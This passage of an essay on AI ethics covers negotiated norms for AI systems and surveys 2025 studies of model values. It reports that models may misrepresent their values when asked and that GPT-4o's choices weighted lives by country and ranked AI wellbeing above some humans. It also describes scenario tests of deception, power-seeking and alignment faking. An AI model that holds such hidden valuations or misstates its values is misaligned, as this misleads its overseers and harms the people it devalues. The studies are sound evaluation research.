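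They want the people affected by AI systems to negotiate the norms. They expect people to agree on norms much more easily than on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences. They also doubt that any developer would have an incentive to build an impartial maximizer. If actual agreement is impossible, a system could follow the norms people would hypothetically agree to, but it would have to work out what those were.

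How well this protects people depends on what makes an agreement fair. If an agreement is fair as long as everyone gains compared with a fair starting point, people with little to offer might get little protection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a stricter test, under which norms must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. Ana could reasonably reject a norm that allowed the machine to replace her. But people who don't exist can't take part in negotiations, so a generation that was content to be the last might agree to let humanity die out.

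Norms for a job also don't settle every question the job may raise. Unlike a travel assistant, a system that advises a government on population policy needs a view about how many people there should be, and whoever negotiates its norms will have to decide whether possible people count.

### What developers give their models

Much of today's training already works through norms of this kind, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, even though developers describe it as learning human preferences. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether they are helpful, harmless or truthful, and their ratings help the model learn those standards.

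Developers' published principles also suggest that a model should balance several values, which is a different task from maximizing preference satisfaction. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) draws on Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, OpenAI's Model Spec, and theories of human values to compile a list of such values, including truthfulness and care.

Developers publish the principles they intend a model to follow, but training may produce something else. Asking a model about its values may not reveal what training produced, because a capable model can misrepresent them. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* therefore infers models' values from their choices in detailed scenarios involving deception, seeking power and pretending to be aligned.

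*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that a model's choices can differ from its stated values. The researchers had models compare outcomes such as different numbers of lives in different countries. They fitted a logarithmic curve to each kind of outcome and calculated how much of one kind a model treated as equal to a given amount of another. In the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, lives in the United States counted for much less than lives in China, and lives in China for less than lives in Pakistan, although the model might deny this if asked directly. The wellbeing of other AI agents also counted for more than that of some humans. A powerful machine that acted on those values would have an extra reason to let AIs replace people, though choices in a questionnaire don't show that a model would kill anyone.

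Other results are more reassuring about killing. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested models on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which separately measures support for harming some people to help others and for impartial concern for everyone. The models tended to strongly reject the harm and strongly endorse the impartial concern. People are more moderate. A survey of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries found average scores of 3.38 for harm and 3.88 for impartial concern, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers tested the models only in English and discarded some models' results as too inconsistent.

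*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) tested the models on familiar dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one person. Seven models endorsed pulling the lever and one declined to choose. When the only way to save the five was to push someone off a footbridge, six models rejected pushing, one declined to choose and Google's Gemini endorsed it. In a lifeboat case where the models had to exclude someone, they most often left out the artist or the elderly grandmother, usually citing physical ability or useful skills.

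The trolley, footbridge and lifeboat cases all concern people who already exist. A model could refuse to push anyone off a bridge and still rate preventing every future birth as acceptable. To test for this, researchers would have to give it choices in which nobody dies early but the number of people ever born changes.
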